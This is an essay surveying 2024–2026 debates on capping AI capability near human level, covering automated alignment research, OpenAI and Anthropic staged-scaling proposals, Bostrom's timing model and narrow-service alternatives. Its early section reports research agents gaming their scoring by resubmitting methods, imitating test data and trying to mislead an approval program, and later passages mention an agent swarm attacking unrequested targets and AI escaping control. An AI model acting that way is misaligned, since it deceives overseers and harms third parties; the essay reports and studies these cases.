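Fortune (2024) listed Jan Hendrik Kirchner among the researchers who left OpenAI after Sutskever and Leike. He later joined Anthropic and helped run the closest thing yet to a test of the 2023 plan. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether AI agents could find ways to train bad behaviour out of other models.

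They chose ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and applied it to a small language model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their scores and code. The agents weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

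Three to five public tests measured each failure. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that went from 40% honest answers to 70% would therefore score 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. Scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.43 but a geometric mean of 0.33, and a method that brings no improvement on just one of the tests scores zero overall. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

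The agents improved on all ten failures. For each one, their top method also helped on an extra test they had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly worked in longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had each published on at least one of the failures. The researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips used for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Starting the agents with a human idea made no clear difference.

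This comparison strongly favours the agents, since the people got one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The scoring adds to the agents' advantage, because an idea that helps with four tests but misses the fifth scores zero, and only someone who sees the scores can fix it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea passed the checks with a score above zero. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence that agents can search through methods on a scale people can't match, with people choosing the tests and refining what the agents find. They say they don't treat it as a direct comparison.

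A smaller experiment came closer to the staged plan. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which they used as a rough measure of general ability, and Opus 4.8 scores 158. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. But the early version had already had some alignment training, the score covers only the ten failures, and the two models are only two points apart on the capabilities index. The experiment did not show whether a model could do the same for a far more capable successor.

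A monitoring program also found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it made training data that imitated a test, and in eight, it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that pursued high scores harder might tamper with the scoring itself.

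### Whether safety research needs more than human ability

The results support the claim that AI can do useful alignment research before it far exceeds people at everything. However, every task in the experiment came with a test that showed the agents whether they had succeeded. Chen and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to research without such tests, like finding information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers. They cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on such problems because people judge the work imperfectly and miss mistakes. There are also no tests for failures nobody has seen yet, which may matter most in a model stronger than any before it.

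A commenter on Carlsmith's essay raised the same worry about theory. AI systems might produce an account of how artificial minds work that makes many correct predictions but is subtly wrong in a way that later lets a system escape control. The commenter didn't know whether people could detect the error.

If human-level researchers can't do this part of the work, developers would need stronger ones, and those might already be past *D*. But human ability is plausibly enough. Human researchers have made progress on hard theoretical questions, and thousands of tireless copies of a human-level AI might make much more. Weak judgement is also a problem at any level of ability. A brilliant safety proof that nobody can follow isn't obviously more useful than a mediocre one. Checking the work seems to be a bigger obstacle than producing it, and raising the ceiling doesn't clearly help people check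 it.

The same kind of agent can also speed up the other feedback loop. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. In that case, giving both kinds of research equal access to AI would widen the gap between alignment and capability, so a staged plan would have to give safety research an advantage.

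### The proposals of November 2026

Two of the largest AI companies published plans to raise AI capability in stages on 30 November 2026. In an essay for OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limiting how smart AI becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and "as human capabilities grow". Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor the models.

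Altman and Brockman want these limits even if developers build a perfectly aligned AI, because people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. This is a considerable change from 2023, when OpenAI hoped to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years, which would have opened the way to building it.

Perfect alignment may not remove the need for a separate limit on capability, even if the system would step back whenever people wanted it to. A child with a devoted and much cleverer guardian isn't in charge of her own life, even if the guardian always does what is best for her and stops when she objects, because she often won't know what to object to. Someone who cares mainly about good outcomes may accept this, but someone who wants people to make their own decisions probably won't. NDTV Profit (2026) quotes a post in which Altman called the choice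 of how much smarter AI should become "a very deep question" for society. In the short term, he expects monitoring and alignment to set the limits.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had begun in September to argue for slower AI development. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI was speeding up progress across the industry by helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

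Amodei's case for slowing down in 2026 closely resembles Carlsmith's. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong and how to build AI well, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

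In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. He still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and because he expects great benefits from AI and believes people can build it safely. The newspaper Diario TI describes the two principles most relevant to raising capability in stages. Under the first, a regulator could block the training or use of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Under the second, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt.

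The exemption gives safety researchers an advantage they would otherwise lack, because only they could use the new model for two or three months. The wait would also matter most when progress was fastest. Suppose, for simplicity, that a company does no work on the next model while it waits. The number of new models a year would then be 365 divided by the sum of the building time and the wait, both in days.

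| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 a year | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 a year | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52.1 a year | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

A 90-day wait would slow a company that needed six months per model by about a third, but it would slow one that needed a week by more than 90%. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because engineers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. A company might also avoid the rule by taking many small steps, none of which produced a "much more capable" model. The rule also wouldn't limit how much capability rises each time.

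Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving well over 100 people toward such work. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is a small fraction of the year or two he hoped for in September. He presents the measures as experiments, not permanent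 commitments.

### Whether human ability can grow enough to matter

Altman and Brockman tie the ceiling partly to human ability, so it would rise if people became more capable. Unaided human ability will probably change very little over the next few years, while METR's estimate suggests that AI is improving faster than before. Carlsmith reports that the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, wanted people to enhance their own intelligence first and then leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. He expects this to take a while and to need something like a long global pause, which neither OpenAI nor Amodei proposes.

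People can also become more capable by using AI. A programmer with a good AI assistant can check far more code than she could alone, so she could supervise a stronger system. But if this counts as human ability, the ceiling rises whenever AI improves. She may also be unable to tell whether her assistant is right, and then she is only trusting the weaker system instead of the stronger one. That would be an improvement if people had good reason to trust the weaker system, as Sonnet 5 might be easier to trust than its successor, but whether they do depends on safety methods. For the near future, then, growth in human ability adds little to the other condition Altman and Brockman set, which is confidence in safety.

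### Who decides on each increase

Neither proposal specifies where the first limit should be. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman also don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. The two men want developers to work out common standards together, and they give governments no specific role. Amodei says voluntary rules aren't enough and would have a qualified agency set the thresholds.

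The lack of a number is partly defensible, because a system's abilities are uneven and a rule based on whether people can still monitor it may be more useful than any single score. But someone has to decide in advance what counts as adequate monitoring. Otherwise, a company that wants to release a model can decide afterwards that its monitoring was good enough. By Kahn's account, even the Superalignment team's 20% figure didn't help, because nobody had agreed what it was 20% of in any given year.

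Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's plan. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports and outside testing, but asks who would audit the reports and whether a bad result would stop anything. He thinks a company could game the reports fairly easily. To address the problem of checking, Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes this, but says that companies have so far given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

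Others think no schedule for increasing AI's capabilities is safe enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

Mowshowitz also says Amodei doesn't explain in his essay why he believes people can build such AI safely, or how he would notice if they couldn't. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every country and company joined it. If Amodei said yes, he would disagree with supporters of a long-lasting ceiling mainly about whether others could be made to comply. If he said no, he would have to defend his confidence in safety or argue that the benefits are worth the risk.

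## The case for aiming above human level

Supporters of a ceiling would keep general AI near human ability for months, for years or indefinitely. Other people want developers to aim higher from the start. Some hope AI will solve problems that people can't, and some think too many people would die during a delay. Others see nothing special about the human level, or think people will need superhuman AI to protect them from other powerful AI. These reasons don't depend on one another.

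### Problems the best people haven't solved

A million extra doctors could treat many more patients, but they might not find a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which capable researchers have sought for decades. Human-level AI might similarly add a lot of labour without solving the hardest problems. If those problems need better thinking, not just more of it, only a system above human level will help.

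Two years before he called for slower development, Dario Amodei (2024) argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could compress a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years. He thought it could help cure most diseases, treat mental illness, speed up growth in poor countries and strengthen democratic institutions.

That would be 10 to 20 times the usual pace, and extra labour would probably provide only part of the speedup. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years no matter how many researchers work on it, so only two can run one after another in a decade. More researchers could run more trials at the same time, but a better researcher might choose the right drug the first time. Better thinking is therefore most valuable where experiments are slow, although even the right drug would still need a trial.

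Amodei doesn't think the benefits settle the matter. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that it is deeply unclear whether society is mature enough to handle so much power.

Mathematics offers a cleaner test than medicine because it needs no trials and mathematicians publish lists of problems they can't solve. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a solution to one of the most famous problems on those lists. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's proof, it can, through a vortex that tightens and spins ever faster while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

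International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that, when the news came out, nobody had independently verified the proof and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, had not accepted it. The institute requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours*, so it couldn't recognise the result before September 2028. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) nonetheless treats the problem as solved. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, mentions rumours among mathematicians about where the proof came from and says OpenAI denied all the allegations.

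However, OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anyone can rerun that check, so a hidden gap in the reasoning is unlikely. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the problem the institute posed. Even so, a checkable proof is much better evidence than OpenAI's general statements about its models' mathematical ability.

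Even if the proof is right, it doesn't show that each AI agent thought better than a mathematician. International Business Times reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens. If human thought runs at seven tokens a second, as Aguirre estimates, one person would need about 590 years without sleep to think that much. The agents may have succeeded through speed and numbers, in which case capping each agent's ability might not have prevented the discovery.

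The problem may not have been far beyond human reach either. OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours about two researchers, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who turned out to have solved a related problem about a different set of fluid equations. The Navier–Stokes result is therefore good evidence that AI can find answers people haven't found, but weaker evidence that people would never have found them.

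### The cost of delay

Nick Bostrom warned about superintelligence in his 2014 book, but he also thinks people can wait too long to build it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing if it goes well.

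His calculations count only the interests of people alive today. In the simplest one, they have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, everyone gets the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 more years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. When the probability of catastrophe is *x*, building it immediately lengthens the average life compared with never building it if

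(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. That limit is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The calculation also rates a 3% chance of living 1,400 years as slightly better than a certain 40 years, and very few people would take that bet. Bostrom makes a similar point, and his later versions give less weight to each extra year.

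Developers can also choose to build superintelligence later. Bostrom supposes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. The best time to launch is when another year of waiting would cost as much life as it saved. On his assumptions, this happens when the risk has fallen to

(*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *k*),

where *m₀* is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m₁* is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and *k* is the rate of safety progress.

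Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 10% of what remains each year, which makes *k* about 0.105. The formula then says to launch when the risk has fallen to 18.6%, which takes 9.4 years. About a fifth of the people alive at the start would die in the meantime. Waiting another year would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting would no longer help.

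The best wait varies a great deal with the starting risk and the rate of progress:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

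The best wait is short if safety work is very fast, because most of the work is soon done. If it is very slow, waiting usually achieves too little to justify the delay. But these results depend heavily on how much people care about the distant future. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, the best option in the table is to launch at once, but the best wait becomes 29 years if people value each later year of life 3% less than the one before.

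Bostrom finds that a pause is most valuable after developers have a system capable of AGI but before they deploy it fully. Researchers can then test the real system instead of guessing what it will be like, and use it to help with safety work. In one of his scenarios, the best pause lasts 16 months, during which the risk falls from 50% to about 26%. Another five years of pause would lower it only to about 20%. He chose the rates of progress to illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured them.

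Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Carlsmith also thinks time is most valuable late in development, but in Bostrom's calculations it is often best to speed up before the pause as well. The best launch date in those calculations is also earlier for people who are old, sick or poor, since they have less to lose and less time to wait, and later for people who are young and healthy.

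The main objection is that Bostrom leaves out people who haven't been born yet. Suppose humanity could otherwise last another million years. A ten-year delay would take up only 0.001% of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 100,000. Bostrom acknowledges this and cites his 2003 work showing that even very long delays can be best if future people are counted.

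In an earlier model, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole. He was surprised that the figure was so high, but it is far below 97%, or even 18.6%. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk than humanity should. This is a reason not to leave the timing to a few developers, even if they would die in a catastrophe too.

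One commenter under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that ignoring future people decides the answer in advance. People alive today also want their children to have children, the commenter said, so even a policy that served only existing people should give some weight to humanity's survival. Another commenter replied that most people act as if they care mainly about the living, and cited a survey in which participants didn't see extinction as uniquely bad, though that doesn't mean they were indifferent to it. Bostrom replied that the view he had analysed might be one part of a better view, but that he wouldn't endorse it as the whole truth.

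Bostrom's calculation is useful because it estimates the harm done by delay, which people who want a ceiling often leave out. But it doesn't justify hurrying unless people give future generations very little weight or the risk is already low. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. Someone his age should be fairly impatient on Bostrom's assumptions, so he and Bostrom probably also disagree about how large the risk is and how fast safety work can reduce it.

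### Whether human level is an arbitrary mark

Some researchers think it makes little sense to aim for human-level AI because human ability isn't a natural benchmark. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that people think their own intelligence is general only because they can't see what they are unable to do. Their co-author Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, has defended this view for years.

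One argument for aiming above human level is that evolution made people good at what helped them survive, such as walking and recognising objects, and poor at much else. For example, Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player of all time, is much better at chess than other people but far worse than a program that is not especially hard to write.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk disagree with this argument, saying it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say that, given enough time, memory and data, a human brain could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real conditions people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides may be right, since the first claim is about what brains could do in principle and the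 second is about what people manage in a lifetime.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different target, which they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system with this intelligence could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. The researchers would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, because a list of skills to test would never end. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

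They don't expect one system to be best at everything. A system with limited resources has to divide them among its tasks, and training on one task can make it worse at another. They point to AlphaFold, which became extremely good at predicting protein structures because its designers built it for that. They doubt that an AI that also had to fold laundry would predict them as well.

This part of the argument is plausible but not decisive. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks can also help when the tasks have something in common. A large general model can also contain specialised parts. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra, one of its general models, to help put the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, which is highly specialised work.

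The larger problem is that an arbitrary mark can still be a good place to stop. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is somewhat arbitrary, but it reflects how quickly drivers react and how badly a crash hurts people. Human ability matters in a similar way because people have to check what AI does. Goldfeder and colleagues show that progress in AI needn't end at human level, but they say little about whether people could supervise a system that learned to exceed them at anything important. Their target might even make supervision harder, because a system that matched people when it was tested could be well beyond them within days.

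Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, starts from nearly the same premise and ends with a warning. He defines a general intelligence as one that can learn anything any other agent can learn, a definition people don't meet. Most can't multiply 317 by 913 in their heads, and no unaided person can work out a password from the sound of typing or tell from a retinal image whether someone smokes. Narrow AI systems could already do the last two in 2020.

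By this definition, a truly general AI would be superintelligent, since it could do many things that no person can learn. Yampolskiy thinks it would therefore be much harder to control than a human-level system. He adds that even a narrower AI could be dangerous if it were better than people in a few strategic areas. If he is right, people can accept LeCun's view of human intelligence and still want to limit AI's capabilities, but the limit should depend on what a system is superhuman at.

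### Protection from other AI

If one developer stops at human level, others can still go further. One reason to exceed human level is to gain the power to prevent others from building dangerous AI, an intervention that writers on AI safety call a "pivotal act". A system weak enough to be safe may be too weak to do this. If so, a developer that holds its own AI at human level leaves the decision whether to go further to someone less careful.

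Even if no weak system could stop a determined rival by itself, it doesn't follow that people should build a strong one. As with Goertzel's AI Nanny, the makers of a system that could override every other developer in the world would probably have to solve most of alignment before they could build it safely. Governments might also stop rivals themselves. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard superintelligence as almost certain doom, want nations to ban advanced AI and the computing infrastructure behind it. Human-level AI could help enforce such a ban, for example by looking for unusual power use at data centres, even if it couldn't impose one.

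The political scientist Rafizadeh suggests that a superintelligence might be kind and peaceful, since his impression is that very intelligent people often are. If that were true, a powerful protector would be much less worrying. But it would be unwise to rely on this, because he has only that impression as evidence and concedes that nobody has observed intelligence at that scale.

Protection can also mean keeping up with attackers. An article in Persuasion opposing a proposed treaty to ban superintelligence points out that an AI that could design a deadly virus could also help design a vaccine against it. The article says AI could also help with asteroids, climate change and failing power grids. A ban might therefore take away the tools people need most.

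How well this works depends on whether attack or defence is easier. An attacker who has designed a virus only has to release it once, while defenders have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and persuade billions of people to take it. Better AI speeds up design but helps much less with the other steps. Defenders have a better chance in computer security, because a company can search its own software for flaws before attackers see it. But an attacker may need only one flaw, and if a program has 1,000, a company that fixes 99% of them still leaves ten.

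Defenders' AI also only needs to be capable enough to match the attackers' AI. If every developer kept to a human-level ceiling, defenders wouldn't need superhuman systems to keep up, but they might if only careful developers did. The protection argument therefore mostly counts against a ceiling that some people can ignore.

Bostrom gives another reason not to stay near human level for long. Systems just short of AGI might spread the ability to make biological weapons, or fill the sky with autonomous drones, before anything could counter them. In one of his scenarios with a starting risk of 20%, the best pause is about nine months. If the world became dangerous enough to double the death rate, the best pause would be less than four months. But he assumes that superintelligence would remove the new dangers if it went well. A ceiling low enough to rule out the dangerous systems would avoid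 those dangers too.

### How much narrow tools could supply

Much of this case is weaker if, as Aguirre argues, narrow superhuman tools can provide most of the same benefits. A program that designed vaccines, for example, could help defenders, although attackers could misuse it.

Narrow tools would also change Bostrom's calculation. He says specialised AI, or medical research without AI, might find treatments for ageing before anyone launches a superintelligence. If people became confident that such treatments would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because fewer people would die during that time than during a ten-year wait now. He finds it more plausible that the treatments would come first if AGI is still decades away, since new medicines need long trials and then take time to reach everyone.

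Narrow tools are less promising when nobody knows what kind of tool to build. The designers of AlphaFold knew they wanted the shape of a protein, and could compare its answers with shapes scientists had already measured. Researchers who don't know why a disease occurs may need help choosing which question to ask, which takes knowledge of many fields. General AI has the clearest advantage on problems like these. But a general system of human ability could do some of this work and pass the well-defined parts to narrow tools, so the case for aiming above human level depends on how many important problems such a system still couldn't solve, even with those tools.

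## The case for building to the needs of a profession

A hospital hiring a radiologist asks whether candidates can read scans reliably and will tell the surgeon when they aren't sure, not how intelligent they are in general. Some people want AI developers to choose their targets the same way, by starting from a job, working out what it requires and building a system to do it. The system might be far better than people at some of the work and useless at everything else.

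Supporters of this view disagree about whether a job should determine which tasks the system does, how well it does them, or how it treats the people it works for.

### A collection of services

People value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car or caring for a patient, and none of these services needs every ability. From this, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) concludes that people need a general way to produce new services, not a single general AI. Drexler calls the result Comprehensive AI Services, where "comprehensive" is meant to be as broad as "general" is in AGI. Society would have AI for practically any task, but no one system would have to be good at all of them.

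Drexler separates doing a job from improving the AI that does it, whereas in the usual picture of AGI one agent does both. For example, a hospital that wants a system to plan radiotherapy would describe the job to a development service. The service would ask questions, suggest a design, build and test the planner, and update it after use. The planner itself would have no tools for building AI and couldn't rewrite its own code.

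Progress could still be fast. AI research consists of tasks that AI can take over one by one, so AI would speed up its own development even if no system ever modified itself. Comprehensive services therefore allow recursive improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, but move it into a process that people can inspect.

Drexler expects this arrangement to be safer for ordinary engineering reasons. Developers can test each part separately, limit its information and memory, and have independently built systems check one another's work. He thinks such systems would struggle to deceive people together, because a single honest system could expose the rest. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 60% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it about 1% of the time, compared with 40% if they are copies with the same blind spot.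 This benefit depends on having systems that really differ from one another, which a company that runs everything on one model doesn't have.

Drexler acknowledges that someone could still use AI services to build a dangerous agent, commit crimes or make addictive products, and that a group of services might start to behave like an agent although nobody designed it to. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. He expects people to build AGI agents unless someone actively prevents it, because so many people dream of doing so.

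He is therefore not predicting that nobody will build such agents when he claims that they offer "no compelling value". The claim is also doubtful, because an investor who only wants money might well prefer an agent that looks for profit anywhere to a catalogue of services she has to combine herself.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum more than four years after the report, objected that the report had neglected foundation models. These are large models that developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. After reading the report, the essay's author had expected developers to train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy.

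The objection is a good one, but Drexler partly anticipated it with one of his main examples, translation. A system that translates chemistry textbooks well has to know some chemistry, and one that translates novels well has to know about people. Each system's task is still tightly limited, since it only turns one text into another and then stops. Drexler concluded that developers can limit a system's task without limiting its knowledge. Developers do this when they adapt a foundation model to one job.

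However, few jobs are as self-contained as translation. A model that can also search the web, write programs and send messages can apply its training in many more ways. When a company sells a general model as a medical assistant, people ask it to do different things, but its capabilities may be unchanged.

### Medicine as the first field

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants AI that is far more capable than people but kept within limits. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) calls this "humanist superintelligence" and describes it as always serving people. Its systems would focus on particular problems, "tend towards the domain specific" and have restricted autonomy. Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability, according to *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025).

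Microsoft announced this, and Suleyman promised restraint, just as the company became free to build much larger systems than before. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI and capped the size of the models it could train. Suleyman called the cap a big limitation for a company of Microsoft's scale.

Medicine is Suleyman's leading example. He uses "medical superintelligence" to mean expert-level performance across the full range of diagnosis, along with planning and prediction in working hospitals. *Microsoft Charts Ambitious AI Vision Beyond OpenAI*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, cites a Reuters report that the new team would start with diagnosis and that he could see a path to medical superintelligence within two to three years.

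As evidence, Suleyman cites MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that solved 85% of a set of diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors reached at most about 20% and ordered many more expensive tests. The result is impressive, but Microsoft is describing its own system, and the puzzles are unusually hard. A high score on rare diseases is little evidence of how well the system would handle sore throats and back pain. Trials in which doctors work with AI come closer to testing what the profession needs.

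He argues that a series of focused systems would pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges" than one unlimited system. That seems likely for a program that only takes in test results and returns a list of possible diagnoses. But the essay offers no evidence for the claim, and a system limited to one field can still be dangerous. Medicine, for example, overlaps with the biology needed to make a dangerous virus. Yampolskiy's warning about AI that outperforms people in a few strategic areas applies here, even if the AI can do nothing else.

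It is also unclear how firmly the plan limits each system to one field. Besides medicine and clean energy, Suleyman wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, act and get things done. Such a companion would be a general assistant, because it would have to help with whatever its owner is doing, whether filing a tax return or going through a divorce. To be safer than other general assistants, it would have to rely on limits on its autonomy and on its devotion to people's interests.

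Competition is a problem for this plan, just as it is for a human-level ceiling. Suleyman admits that developers of less safe superintelligence may be able to move faster, and that companies and governments would have to coordinate.

### The norms of a role

A patient with a cold may want antibiotics, which don't work against colds. A good doctor explains this and doesn't prescribe them. An AI that simply gave patients what they wanted would be a bad doctor, however much medicine it knew.

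*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI should follow the standards that suit its social role. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road. Developers usually describe alignment as making AI satisfy people's preferences, but preferences change over time, differ from one setting to another and are sometimes unacceptable. People may also have no settled preference between two very different options.

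They point out that developers already do something close to this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they rate higher. The raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful, rather than whether it suits their own lives. So although developers call these ratings preferences, they teach the model a standard for good answers.

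Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest some standards for a general assistant. It shouldn't assume it knows what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it should help the person understand the options and not pretend one is best. It should respect people's values, let them change, and refuse to harm others. Much of this would suit a doctor too. A patient might have to choose between an operation with a long recovery and a drug with permanent side effects, and medical knowledge alone isn't enough to decide which is better for her.

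Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. In medicine, this group would include patients, families, doctors and hospitals. They think people can agree on rules of conduct more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. They also warn against simply counting votes, because most raters may overlook a form of discrimination that doesn't affect them. Developers might instead give more weight to the people a mistake would hurt most.

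If the parties can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would sometimes fall back on norms that the parties would hypothetically have agreed to. This is less reassuring, because someone has to decide what the others would have accepted. An AI company and a patients' group would probably imagine different agreements.

Existing professional norms aren't a complete answer either. Some protect the profession as well as its clients. A rule that only doctors may prescribe keeps patients safe from quacks, but it also keeps doctors' fees up. Other norms assume the professional is one person. A doctor with a mistaken belief about a drug can harm only her own patients, whereas an AI system with a mistake that affects 0.1% of consultations would repeat it 10,000 times in ten million.

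Drexler gives a reason for optimism about running many copies of a system. If the copies share what they learn, developers can correct an error in all of them once one has made it. With *N* copies and prompt corrections, the chance that any particular copy makes a given new error is at most about 1/*N*. This works best for errors that people notice at once, such as a car crash. A missed cancer might go unnoticed for two years, and every copy would keep missing similar cancers during that time.

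### Field, level and conduct

These proposals sound alike because each rejects the goal of one AI that does everything, but they restrict different things.

| Proposal | Field of work | Level of ability | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Each system has a limited task, and together they cover everything | As high as the task rewards | Set for each service, with human guidance |
| Suleyman | Tends towards one field at a time | Far above the best people | Under human control, with limited autonomy |
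| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | As broad as the role | Left open | Follows standards that the people affected have negotiated |

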